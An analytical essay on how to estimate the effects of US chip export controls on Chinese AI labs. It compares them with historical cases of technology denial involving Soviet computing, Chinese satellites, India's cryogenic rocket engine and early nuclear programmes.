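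The extended trend is the counterfactual, so anything else that changes the trend counts as an effect of the rule. The timing of rule changes also isn't random, because Washington tends to tighten the rules after a Chinese success or after someone finds a gap in them. If the success was partly luck, the next results would probably have been less impressive under any policy, but the estimate would attribute the decline to the rule.

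### How long a rule takes to show

When sales stop, labs keep the chips they already have. Suppose a lab planned to triple its computing power every year but can no longer buy chips. It would have 76% of the planned amount after three months, 58% after six and 33% after a year. A rule against renting can take away chips that a lab is already using, so it should hurt the lab sooner.

The lab also needs time to train and test a model, so the wait before a rule affects a released model is roughly

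Wait = grace period + time the stockpile lasts + time to train and release a model

If a rule has a grace period of 3 months, stockpiled chips last 12 months, and training and releasing a model takes 6 months, the rule's effect first shows after 21 months. These numbers are invented, but BIS issued major chip rules in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. With a 21-month wait, the effect of the first rule would show in July 2024, after the second rule and five months before the third.

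DeepSeek's history suggests that waits of this length are realistic. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to Allen, and at most four other Chinese companies had as many. DeepSeek released V3, which it trained on H800s, fourteen months after the United States banned their sale.

### Huawei's loss of TSMC in 2020

After the United States added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, TSMC could still make Huawei's chips. The May 2020 rule ended that, with a grace period until September for chips already in production. American officials could expect Huawei to run short of advanced processors once it used up its stock.

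The timing of Huawei's drop in revenue is consistent with an effect of the controls. Its annual reports show revenue falling 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, then recovering to 862 billion by 2024. But Huawei sold its Honor phone business in November 2020 so that Honor could buy chips again, which moved some of the lost revenue to another Chinese company. Huawei had also lost Google's apps in 2019, which hurt its phone sales abroad regardless of which chips the phones used.

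The recovery is also hard to interpret. Allen dates SMIC's production of 7-nanometre chips to July 2021, ten months after the grace period ended. SMIC must have started developing the process well before it lost access to American technology, so denial can't explain all of this progress. Part of Huawei's apparent success in replacing TSMC came from TSMC itself, through the shell companies.

The episode is good evidence that a cut-off can hurt a large company within about a year. It is much weaker evidence about Chinese AI as a whole, because Chinese AI developers could still buy Nvidia's best chips in 2020 and 2021.

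### The October 2022 and October 2023 rules

Government sources told Allen that in October 2022 Washington expected Chinese buyers to have to make do with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. It also expected Nvidia to take several years to design a new chip that complied with the rules.

Nvidia slowed the data links on finished A100s by blowing some of the fuses it builds into its chips to work around manufacturing defects, so it needed no new design. Officials realised by December 2022 that the rule would not work as intended, but they didn't close the gap until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though that figure isn't limited to AI chips.

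A study that counts China as cut off from October 2022 therefore includes a year in which Chinese labs could still buy chips that did calculations as fast as the banned ones, so it will probably underestimate the effect of the controls. The AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 distorts the result further.

October 2023 is a better starting date. Allen knows of no public evidence of large-scale chip smuggling before then, but industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. The news site The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Buyers have little reason to pay smugglers for something they can get legally, so the second rule evidently restricted supply, although the smuggling also weakened the rule.

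China's capability lag grew and then shrank after the October 2023 rule. On Epoch AI's measure, it peaked at fourteen months in May 2024. By January 2025, in Allen's judgement, DeepSeek's models were comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. These changes don't show that denial first hurt China and then spurred it on. The peak was the time China had taken to pass GPT-4, which OpenAI had released seven months before the rule, and DeepSeek had trained V3 on a chip that was legal to export to China until the rule.

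Controls on chipmaking equipment can take even longer to have a visible effect. Two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought more American tools than they needed because they expected further controls. Allen's sources say SMIC bought the surplus in a sale completed in early 2025. SMIC could then expand its 7-nanometre production with equipment that the controls were meant to keep from it.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

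In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip better suited to running models than to training them. The first effect to look for was therefore a shortage of computing capacity to serve users. The clearest immediate effect was on Nvidia, which took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, as Jin and colleagues note. The charge confirms that the rule stopped shipments, but it doesn't measure any loss of progress in China.

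That August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Supporters of the controls would predict such a delay. But Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, so Beijing's industrial policy was also a cause. DeepSeek's success in January had also increased demand for computing power across China, and a shortage could have developed even without a new rule.

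The US government allowed H20 sales to China again in August 2025. President Trump announced in December that it would also allow H200 sales, and it did so from January 2026. But the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying either chip.

These reversals are poor tests because they loosened the rules but hardly changed what technology China had. Economists would say that they lack a first stage, meaning that the policy did not change the access to technology through which it was supposed to affect AI progress. A researcher who dated a loosening from January 2026 might credit it with Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced that July, although there is no sign that H200 sales contributed to it. Washington can tighten the controls by itself, but loosening them has an effect only if Beijing lets companies buy.

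### Code copying and efficiency research

Jin and colleagues ran a formal event study of code copying around four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. They found a rise of one extra copy per repository every seven weeks among developers they identified as Chinese, compared with one every 83 weeks among those they identified as American. The difference was largest around the rules that directly restricted computing power, as one would expect if those rules caused it.

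Holidays may have affected the result. Jin and colleagues' charts compare each week with the week before the event. The week before the October 2022 rule was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese developers would have copied more code the following week even without the rule. The week before the December 2024 rule included Thanksgiving, which lowers the American starting point. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model code with other code, but this corrects for holidays only if they affect both kinds equally.

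Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers posted from 2022 to 2025 for work on six ways to save resources, such as compressing models or running them on phones. After the October 2022 rule, China's output on these subjects grew relative to America's. They describe this as a change in emphasis, but their formula uses the number of papers on these subjects, not their share of each country's papers.

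| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chinese papers on efficiency (10%) | 100 | 200 |
| American AI papers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| American papers on efficiency (10%) | 100 | 120 |
| Chinese lead in efficiency papers | 0 | 80 |

The measure rises by 80 although neither country has changed its emphasis. The data also contain only two quarters before Jin and colleagues' baseline quarter, too few to show whether China was already gaining.

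A real shift towards efficiency is still plausible, because DeepSeek and other labs clearly did such work. That shift would redirect research without proving that progress had sped up. If 100 researchers move from training large models to compressing them, the number of papers on compression rises, but nobody counts the training experiments they didn't run. The extra copying doesn't prove faster progress either, and some of the copies may be of American code, since Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers widely adopted American open models.

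### The overseas computing rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should produce the fastest response, because it can take away computing power that Chinese labs are already using. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100s or 330 of its newer B200s, and cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3.

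A lab can't easily avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several sites, because data centres that share work through a network count as one, as Morrison Foerster explain. The effect may not be immediate, because data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also introduced licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and tightened checks on chip designers, so a study of the rule will measure the combined effect of all these changes.

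Prices have moved first. The cost of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to figures in The Business Times, while Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Inside China, prices for controlled chips have risen, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. A barrier between the two markets should have both effects. But a 7% fall over a few weeks is small, and prices in China may have started rising before the rule.

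Changes in release dates will take longer to appear.

| Company | Date without further delay | Reported expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM-5.5) | November 2026, later moved to the end of the year | First quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot (Kimi K4) | About January 2027, six months after K3 | Mid-2027 if it loses all overseas computing |
| Tencent (next Hunyuan model) | About January 2027, at its 2026 pace | Later, with no date given |

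The dates for Tencent come from iFeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026), which gives an average of one major Hunyuan version every two months in 2026. As of early December, only Z.ai's original date had passed.

Release intervals are also a rough measure of progress. A lab that releases half as often may improve its model by more each time. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro between its major versions, and a count of major releases would omit it. Scores on a fixed capability index would be a better measure.

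### What developers say about the controls

When a company says that a rule has delayed its next model, it is comparing events with its own plans, which researchers would otherwise have to guess. Such statements are the nearest thing to direct evidence of what would have happened without the rule. But Moonshot and Tencent made their 2026 plans under years of earlier controls, so a delay measures only the harm from the latest change.

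In 2023, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that High-Flyer had both the computing power and an ample research budget for DeepSeek's work. In 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The remarks are consistent if the chip stockpile was enough at first and later became too small. Liang had some reason to stress the shortage, because it makes his engineers' achievements look more impressive, but he was also describing a weakness to competitors and American officials.

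Tencent's statement is the most useful because the company's president, Martin Lau, made it on the record to investors the day before the rule took effect. TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports Lau as saying that the restrictions affected both renting and building computing capacity and would inevitably affect training, and that the next Hunyuan model might take longer. He expected Chinese chips to play a growing part in running models rather than training them.

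*小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the call, reports that Tencent had left some prepaid computing contracts, but that its model-serving business and cloud revenue were unaffected for the time being. This is the reverse of FDD's account, in which Chinese labs build good models but struggle to deploy them. A likely explanation is that the new rule covers chips abroad, which companies use heavily for training, while much of the capacity that serves Chinese users is in China.

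Lau had a reason to exaggerate. Tencent's revenue had missed market expectations and its operating profit had fallen, so an outside cause for slower progress was convenient. But investors don't like to hear that a company's main growth project is running late, and a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads them.

Alibaba gave a similar message, with some reassurance. EconoTimes reports that the company expects cloud growth to slow over the coming year but return to its previous pace in 2028, and that it plans to train its next model on Chinese chips. That training run will be a valuable test of how good the substitutes are. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) describes both companies as relying on domestic chips for cloud growth.

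The forecast that Moonshot's release interval could double is weaker evidence, because it comes from anonymous sources and assumes the company loses all its overseas computing. The rule allows access below the threshold and permits licences above it, and Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe.

The forecast makes sense only if Moonshot does at least half of its computing abroad, which fits the report about Kimi K3. Halving Moonshot's pace would require the loss of half of its chips if speed is proportional to compute, or three-quarters under Gan's square-root assumption.

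A company can have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much the controls hurt it. Admitting serious harm suggests to Washington that the controls work and invites more of them. In Beijing, the same admission supports a request for subsidies, scarce Chinese chips or permission to buy Nvidia's. Companies that sell substitutes have a simpler interest in playing down the harm. According to Allen, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi in February 2025 that his concerns about the controls had eased and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028. Nvidia's chief executive argues that China should keep access to Nvidia chips, and the company would gain sales if Washington agreed.

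Together, the statements make it likely that the November rule will delay some Chinese models. Tencent's statement is specific and unflattering, and it doesn't depend on anonymous sources. None of them gives a reliable estimate of the delay in months.

### Two shocks at the same time

Over the same months, American labs were making their models harder to distil. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A person familiar with Moonshot said the new safeguards had slowed its work. Moonshot then turned to models from Google and Meta.

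Suppose Kimi K4 appears in July 2027, six months later than Moonshot's usual pace would suggest. The safeguards could have caused some or all of the delay, though supporters of chip controls would credit the November rule. An interrupted time series can't show how much of the delay each caused, because both changes fall between the same two releases.

The order of events helps a little in separating the causes of GLM-5.5's delay. Z.ai had already moved the release from November to the end of the year, and one of The Business Times' sources blamed the safeguards for part of that delay of about a month. The new computing rule could push the release into 2027, and on this account any further delay would come from the rule. But the source is anonymous, and the industry had expected parts of the rule, so data centres may have turned away Chinese customers before it took effect.

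Comparing labs with different exposure would be more convincing. Suppose, with invented delays, that four kinds of lab fell behind schedule as follows.

| | Did not rely on distillation | Relied on distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Did not rent chips abroad | 0 months | 2 months |
| Rented chips abroad | 4 months | 6 months |

Losing rented chips adds 4 months of delay in both columns, and losing distillation adds 2 months in both rows. If the last figure were 9 months instead of 6, the two losses together would cause 3 months more delay than the sum of their separate effects, and those 3 months couldn't be attributed to either loss alone. This is quite possible, because a lab that can't train on American models' answers has to generate more training data itself, which takes computing power.

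The real labs don't fill the table neatly. Moonshot belongs in the bottom right corner, since it rents computing power abroad and US labs have accused it of large-scale distillation. Z.ai faces the same accusation, but Constantin reports that it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. It should suffer less from the computing rule as a result, though sources still expect some delay. DeepSeek may also be less exposed to the chip rule because it has used Huawei chips for some of its work, according to an analyst quoted by EconoTimes. If Moonshot fell much further behind than Z.ai, that would suggest computing power was the cause, but with only one comparison, the cause could easily be a failed training run.

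### Data that could separate chips from distillation

Evidence from 2027 could do better, because lost computing power and lost distillation should leave different traces.

| Evidence | If lost computing power is the main cause | If lost distillation is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delays at different labs | Longest where labs rented most abroad | Longest where labs distilled most |
| Training runs | Smaller, or spread over more weeks | About the planned size |
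| Score for a given amount of compute | Little change | Falls |
| Chip prices | Rise in China relative to other countries | Little change in the difference |
| Labs outside China that also distil | No similar slowdown | Slow down too |

The score for a given amount of compute is probably the most informative measure. DeepSeek published the number of chip-hours in V3's main training run, and similar figures for GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 would show whether the labs used less compute or got lower scores from the same amount. A lab that had broken the new rule by renting chips would have good reason to withhold its figures.

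Labs outside China face the same safeguards against distillation as Chinese labs but not the same chip controls. If their models also fell behind the American frontier, researchers could use them as a comparison group to estimate the effect of the safeguards separately. Researchers would need to find labs that had relied on distillation about as heavily as the Chinese labs, and few are likely to admit that they had.

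Further policy changes may also separate the two causes. If Google and Meta tightened their safeguards while the chip rules stayed the same, any new delay at Moonshot would point to distillation as the cause. If BIS granted many licences by February or suspended the rule, as it did with the 2025 rule on affiliates, a recovery at Moonshot would point to computing power. These tests require the dates on which labs actually gained or lost access, not just the announcement dates.

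Researchers should record their predictions and the labs' stated release plans before the first results arrive in January. Otherwise, each side can choose afterwards which release to call late, what to compare it with, and which of the two shocks to blame.

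## Historical denial of computers, satellites and rocket engines

The effects of the 2026 rules on Chinese models will not be visible until at least 2027, but the outcomes of some older denials are already known. Western governments kept advanced computers from the Soviet bloc, the United States kept its satellites and its space programme closed to China, and Russia withdrew rocket-engine know-how from India under American pressure. Historians still have to estimate what would have happened in each case without the denial.

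### Causal estimates from single cases

Process tracing means breaking a causal claim into steps and looking for the evidence each step should have left. If denial spurred a programme, there should be evidence that officials approved or expanded it after the denial (or a threat of it), cited the denial as a reason, and supplied money or engineers they had refused before.

Such evidence varies in how much it proves. If a programme began before anyone expected denial, denial can't have caused its start, though it might explain its later budget. Political scientists call this check on timing a hoop test, because failing it rules an explanation out, while passing it adds little support. A secret budget paper that gives the embargo as the reason for extra money is a "smoking gun", which strongly supports the explanation if found, though its absence proves little.

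The difference can be put as a formula:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if denial spurred the programme) / (chance if it did not)

Suppose a historian starts with odds of 1 to 4 that denial spurred a programme. Speeches praising self-reliance would turn up 90% of the time if it did and 80% of the time if it didn't, so finding one barely changes the odds. A secret budget paper would turn up 40% of the time if it did and 5% of the time if it didn't, so finding one multiplies the odds by eight, to 2 to 1. The public record contains far more speeches than budget papers.

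Historians estimate the size of denial's effect by comparing when a country reached a milestone with when it would have reached it without denial. They can estimate the second date from countries that built the same technology without restrictions, or from the denied country's own earlier projects.

### Forgotten failures

Selection bias arises when the cases people study differ systematically from the ones they leave out. Programmes that succeed under embargo become nationally famous, while those that fail often end quietly. Suppose that 30 of 100 programmes succeed under denial, while 50 of 100 similar programmes succeed without it. Denial has prevented 20 successes. A historian who reads only about the 30 will find determined engineers in every case and may conclude that denial motivated them.

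Missile-technology controls applied to Brazil's satellite launcher as well as India's rocket engine. The launcher's first two flights failed in 1997 and 1999. The third rocket exploded on the ground in 2003, killing 21 people, and Brazil dropped the design in 2016. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under similar pressure.

The bias can also make denial look more effective than it was. The Soviet Union, which supporters of controls often cite, might have lost the Cold War even if it had been able to get all the computers it wanted.

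### Computers and chips for the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through CoCom, an informal committee that met in Paris. It added computers to its lists in 1958.

Opinions differ widely on whether the controls worked. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023) calls them successful but adds that the communist economies' isolation helped a great deal. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* also argues that CoCom worked, despite constant complaints about enforcement. But *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a Hoover Institution study of the Soviet case, reports that even research designed to detect an effect found no substantial evidence of a significant one.

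#### How the gap opened

Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, and the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) give enough dates to follow the gap over time.

| Milestone | West | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working stored-program computer | 1949 | 1951 | 2 years |
| Large transistor computer | 1958 | 1964 | 6 years |
| Medium-sized computer with integrated circuits | 1965 | 1972–73 | 7–8 years |
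| Supercomputer | 1976 | 1985 at the earliest | At least 9 years |

The Soviet Union was initially close to the leaders in computing, and most of its lag appeared by the mid-1960s. Goodman attributes the lag largely to Soviet choices. Soviet engineers leaned towards analogue computers, which suited scientific calculation, and neither industry nor the armed forces pressed for machines that could keep records. The government restricted its scientists' travel and made poor use of the Western technology it could get. The Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 M-20 computers, including the transistor version, in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 computers of one series between 1960 and 1963.

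The preference for analogue machines dates from the early 1950s, before CoCom controlled computers, so the claim that the embargo caused it fails the hoop test.

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies began copying IBM's System/360 in a family of computers called Ryad. Compatible machines could run software on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars. Goodman saw no effective way to deny them that software, because IBM had thousands of customers around the world. Even so, copying the machines took as long as IBM had taken to create them.

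According to the CIA, both generations of the Soviet bloc's Ryad computers reached users seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. The bloc had learned to build much better computers but had not reduced its lag behind IBM. Allowing for quality, quantity and cost would add about four years to that lag.

#### Evidence that the embargo delayed Soviet computing

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for the China controls, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export-control work. Mountain thought that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The range covers the whole lead, including any part the controls did not cause, and Mountain was judging his own programme. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet use of Western technology, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint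 on Soviet military development.

Leakage provides better evidence, because if stolen technology helped the Soviet bloc, a tighter embargo would have hurt it. The Pentagon used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet acquisition of technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The Pentagon wanted strict controls, so it had a reason to emphasise the loss, but its 4–6 year figure is plausible because the CIA separately estimated the same lag in microprocessors.

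*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without industrial espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. This is not the effect of the embargo, because spies collected much more than CoCom goods, but it does show that a planned economy could benefit from foreign technology.

Goodman's comparison of Soviet bloc countries supports this. East Germany and Hungary also had planned economies, but they had more contact with Western computing, and Goodman thought they might have more computing ability per person than the Soviet Union.

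#### How much planning failures explain

The CIA listed nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, including quotas that rewarded output over quality, secrecy that kept institutes from learning about each other's work, and managers with little incentive to take risks. Export controls were not on the list, although the CIA thought a complete Western factory could temporarily narrow a particular gap.

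In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a factory in Yerevan to the Soviet Union for making plated-wire computer memory, along with documents detailed enough to build copies. The plant was meant to produce 120 million bits of memory a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity. It fell short even though the Soviet Union had received everything an embargo would have withheld. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the low quality of Soviet metals.

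Levin and colleagues note that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, and that the Soviet Union did not close the gap in between. This is weak evidence about the effect of controls, because the gap might have widened if they had stayed strict. Goodman, writing in 1979, described a decade of considerable Soviet progress based on a massive transfer of foreign technology, but the West was advancing at least as fast.

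There is little evidence that the embargo spurred Soviet computing. The strongest is the BESM-6, a Soviet design from 1965 that was at least ten times as powerful as any other computer in Soviet serial production until 1973, but it was much less powerful than the best American computer of 1964. One could argue that the industry was still inventing while isolated, and that easy access to IBM's software later led it into permanent imitation, but the Soviet government itself chose most of that isolation.

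Planning failures therefore probably explain most of the Soviet lag, with the embargo adding a smaller delay that nobody has measured well. This makes the Soviet case a poor guide to China, because a country that can't use foreign technology loses little when others withhold it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that China is much better at absorbing technology and therefore a harder target for controls. But that ability also means China loses more when a control does block access.

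### Satellites and China's space programme

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed shortly after launch. Engineers from American companies helped investigate, as they had after an earlier failure, and the US government later fined two of the companies over information that might have helped China build missiles. In March 1999 the government moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), thereby regulating them as weapons. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval.

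China's space programme has since grown greatly. New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap*, which criticises the rules, reports 68 Chinese launches in 2024.

| Chinese programme | Approved | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Astronauts and a space station | 1992 | First astronaut in 2003, three-module station in 2022 |
| BeiDou satellite navigation | 1994 | First satellites in 2000, regional service in 2012, global service in 2020 |

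#### Whether exclusion spurred China

China approved its space station and BeiDou years before the American controls of 1999 and 2011, and its 1992 plan already ended in a station. The two programs are often explained as responses to American exclusion, but for those controls that explanation fails the hoop test. Exclusion may still have protected the programs' budgets. If China had joined the International Space Station, its leaders might have found it harder to justify a station of their own.

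Fear of denial better explains BeiDou. China could use the civilian GPS signals, but the American military controlled them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, argues from the satellite precedent that the "mere possibility of denial" led allies and rivals to build alternatives. Europe's Galileo system supports this view, since Europe built it without facing a comparable embargo. China might therefore have built BeiDou even under much friendlier American rules.

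Communications satellites provide the clearest sign of induced innovation. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that no Chinese operator had ordered a satellite subject to US export rules since 1999, and that China had committed to its own large design, the DFH-4, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. But the first DFH-4 failed in orbit in 2006, and Nigeria's failed in 2008 after about 18 months.

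#### Whether the controls slowed China

The controls did the most damage to China's business of launching satellites for foreign customers. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, notes that Chinese rockets made 7 of the 21 launches for the first satellite network of Iridium, an American company, between 1997 and 1999. After that, satellites with American parts could not easily go to China for launch. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes Chinese bids as much as 40% below Western ones, which suggests that China would have won many more customers without the controls.

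De Selding, in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant*, concludes that the rules did not slow China's rocket development at all, because the Chinese government itself wanted so many launches, but did stunt China's growth as a launch exporter. The conclusion about exports follows directly from the ban, but the one about rockets is less certain, since China might have advanced even faster with foreign customers and parts and help from American engineers. Hoffner doubts that the rules did lasting harm to American firms, and says researchers still need to work out how much the rules slowed China.

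#### What happened to American exporters

Critics of the controls usually cite a fall in the American share of the world satellite market. That fall measures the cost to the United States, not the effect on China, and its size is uncertain. The Space Review puts the American share at 83% on average before 1999 and 50% afterwards. Hoffner gives 63% for 1996–98 and 41% for 2002–05.

Timing is a problem for both comparisons. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the customer orders it. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) gives an American share of 61% for 2000, barely lower than before the rules changed. The later fall coincided with the collapse of the internet boom, which bankrupted several American satellite companies. The State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles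 Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

By 2013 the American share had recovered to 69%, although the strict rules were still in force. European companies had sold satellites as "ITAR-free", but the maker of the most successful model turned out to have used American parts all along. American firms did lose some business because of the controls. In a survey, they reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about 17% of foreign sales but only 1% of the industry's revenue. That loss is much smaller than the lasting collapse that the market-share figures seemed to show in 2005.

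### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, but its pumps have to handle hydrogen at about −253°C. India wanted one to lift heavy communications satellites.

In 1991 India's space agency, ISRO, signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for engines and the knowledge to build them. The United States objected that the technology could be used in missiles, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations. In 1993 Russia cancelled the transfer of that knowledge but sold India seven complete rocket stages.

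India began its own cryogenic project in 1994. From 2001, it used Russian stages on its new GSLV rocket. The first flight with an Indian-built cryogenic stage failed in April 2010, and the second succeeded on 5 January 2014.

#### How long the delay was

India's earlier purchase of a French engine design gives an idea of what would have happened if Russia had kept to the contract. ISRO agreed in 1974 to learn how to build France's Viking engine, successfully tested an Indian-made version in 1985 and first flew it in 1993. Europe's Ariane rocket is a more optimistic comparison. European governments approved it in 1973, and it flew with a hydrogen-burning upper stage in 1979.

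| How long India would have needed after 1991 | First successful flight without denial | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years, as Europe did for Ariane | 1997 | 17 years |
| 11 years, as India did to test its Viking engine | 2002 | 12 years |
| 19 years, as India did to fly its Viking engine | 2010 | 4 years |

The Indian comparisons are more realistic than the European one because Europe started with more experience and a larger industry. The 19-year figure looks too long because the Viking engine couldn't fly until the rest of its rocket was ready, and 11 years looks too short given that cryogenic engines are harder to build. A reasonable estimate of the delay is 4 to 12 years.

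Some of the delay had causes other than the denial of Russian know-how. In 1994 Indian police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led ISRO's cryogenic work, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. The United States imposed further sanctions after India's nuclear tests in 1998. The Russian stages may also have made the project less urgent, since India could launch satellites without finishing its own engine.

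#### Whether denial made India stronger

Admirers of the programme argue that the refusal forced Indian engineers to master a technology they would otherwise have copied under licence. Their best evidence is a larger cryogenic engine that ISRO designed itself and flew successfully in 2017.

India already wanted to build its own engines before the refusal, since the 1991 contract included the know-how to do so. Its first cryogenic engine closely followed the Russian design, and its engineers had complete Russian stages to study. Denial sped up the 2014 engine only if India would have taken more than 23 years to build the same engine with Russian help, which is hard to believe.

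The effect of denial on the 2017 engine is harder to judge. With Russian training, ISRO might have designed it sooner, or it might have been satisfied with the licensed engine and never tried. Neither possibility fits the dates better. Brazil faced similar controls and failed after decades of work.

### Still and moving frontiers

India's hydrogen-burning engine was still useful despite arriving 20 years late, because the standard it had to match had barely changed since the 1960s. The American RL10, the first such engine to fly, reached orbit in 1963, and newer versions still launch satellites today. But the launch business had changed. A month before India's success, SpaceX's cheap Falcon 9, which needs no hydrogen engine, put its first communications satellite on course for the same kind of high orbit.

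Satellite navigation, like rocket engines, kept the same basic purpose over time. GPS was fully operational by 1995 and later became more accurate, but BeiDou's function in 2020 was still to show users where they were.

The time needed to catch up depends on both countries' speeds:

Years to catch up = gap / (rival's yearly progress − leader's yearly progress)

Suppose a rival is 20 points behind and gains 4 points a year. The rival catches up in 5 years if the leader stands still, and in 10 years if the leader gains 2 points a year. If the leader also gains 4 points a year, the rival never catches up.

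Soviet computing was close to that last case. The Japanese company that supplied the Yerevan factory stopped making plated-wire memory in the same year it handed the factory over. Tech Monitor reported that the vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had admitted that a fivefold increase in the electronics industry's capacity by 1995 would only keep the lag from growing.

AI chips resemble Soviet computers in this respect, because Nvidia plans to extend its lead over Huawei. If an effort like India's took 20 years to reproduce a 2022 chip, the result would be of almost no use at the frontier.

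Whether the frontier moves also depends on what the denying government is trying to prevent. If it wants to keep a lead in AI, the frontier moves and the Soviet case is the closer comparison. If it wants to keep a rival from reaching a fixed capability, such as a model good enough to guide a particular weapon, the rocket engine case suggests that denial will delay the rival by some years and then stop mattering. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that the Soviet Union trailed in technology from the 1970s onwards but remained a dangerous military opponent. The CIA judged that Soviet planners had enough computers for their most important projects and that other users went short.

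## Historical denial of nuclear technology

A country has to learn to build an atomic bomb only once, and its first test usually gives a firm date for that success. Many countries have tried, and the nuclear powers helped some, refused others and stopped helping a few partway through. Researchers can therefore compare outcomes statistically as well as study individual cases.

The overall record looks good for denial. Dalton (2026) judges that efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have been "remarkably effective", with Israel, India and Pakistan among the few exceptions. How effective they were depends on how many countries would otherwise have built the weapons, and forecasts from the time disagree widely. In 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that up to 25 more might appear within a decade, while a Defense Department memo predicted eight more (Knox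 and Squassoni, 2021). There are nine today, 20 fewer than Kennedy's figure implies but only three fewer than the department's. In either case, alliances and treaties account for part of the gap.

### Four programmes that lost foreign help

Britain took part in the Manhattan Project, and the historian Wellerstein notes that the United States essentially accepted that this would lead to a British atomic bomb. In August 1946, however, Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets. The British government decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. British scientists had worked on the bomb's design but knew much less about producing plutonium, and plutonium production determined how quickly the project advanced.

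The Soviet programme gives a rough idea of how much faster Britain could have built a bomb with continued American help, because Soviet spies had obtained American designs. The Soviet Union held its first test four years after starting its crash programme in August 1945. At that speed Britain would have tested in early 1951, so the ban delayed it by a little under two years. A willing ally could have given more than spies could steal, which would make the delay longer. But British ministers might have felt less need for their own bomb if the Americans had gone on sharing.

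*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that China received Soviet help from 1958 to 1960, including key parts for a uranium-enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to provide a promised sample bomb, and in mid-1960 it withdrew its experts. The Lanzhou plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China tested a bomb that October.

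Chinese engineers therefore needed about three and a half years to finish the plant alone. If Soviet engineers had helped them finish in half that time, China would have tested a bomb in early 1963. The halving is a guess, and Israel's record suggests that foreign help wasn't decisive. Israel had sustained French help from 1959 and took eight years to assemble a weapon, while China took six years from its first Soviet help, even though that help ended halfway through. China code-named its first bomb 596 after June 1959, the month of the Soviet refusal, but it had started its weapons programme in 1955, so the refusal can explain at most some of the later effort.

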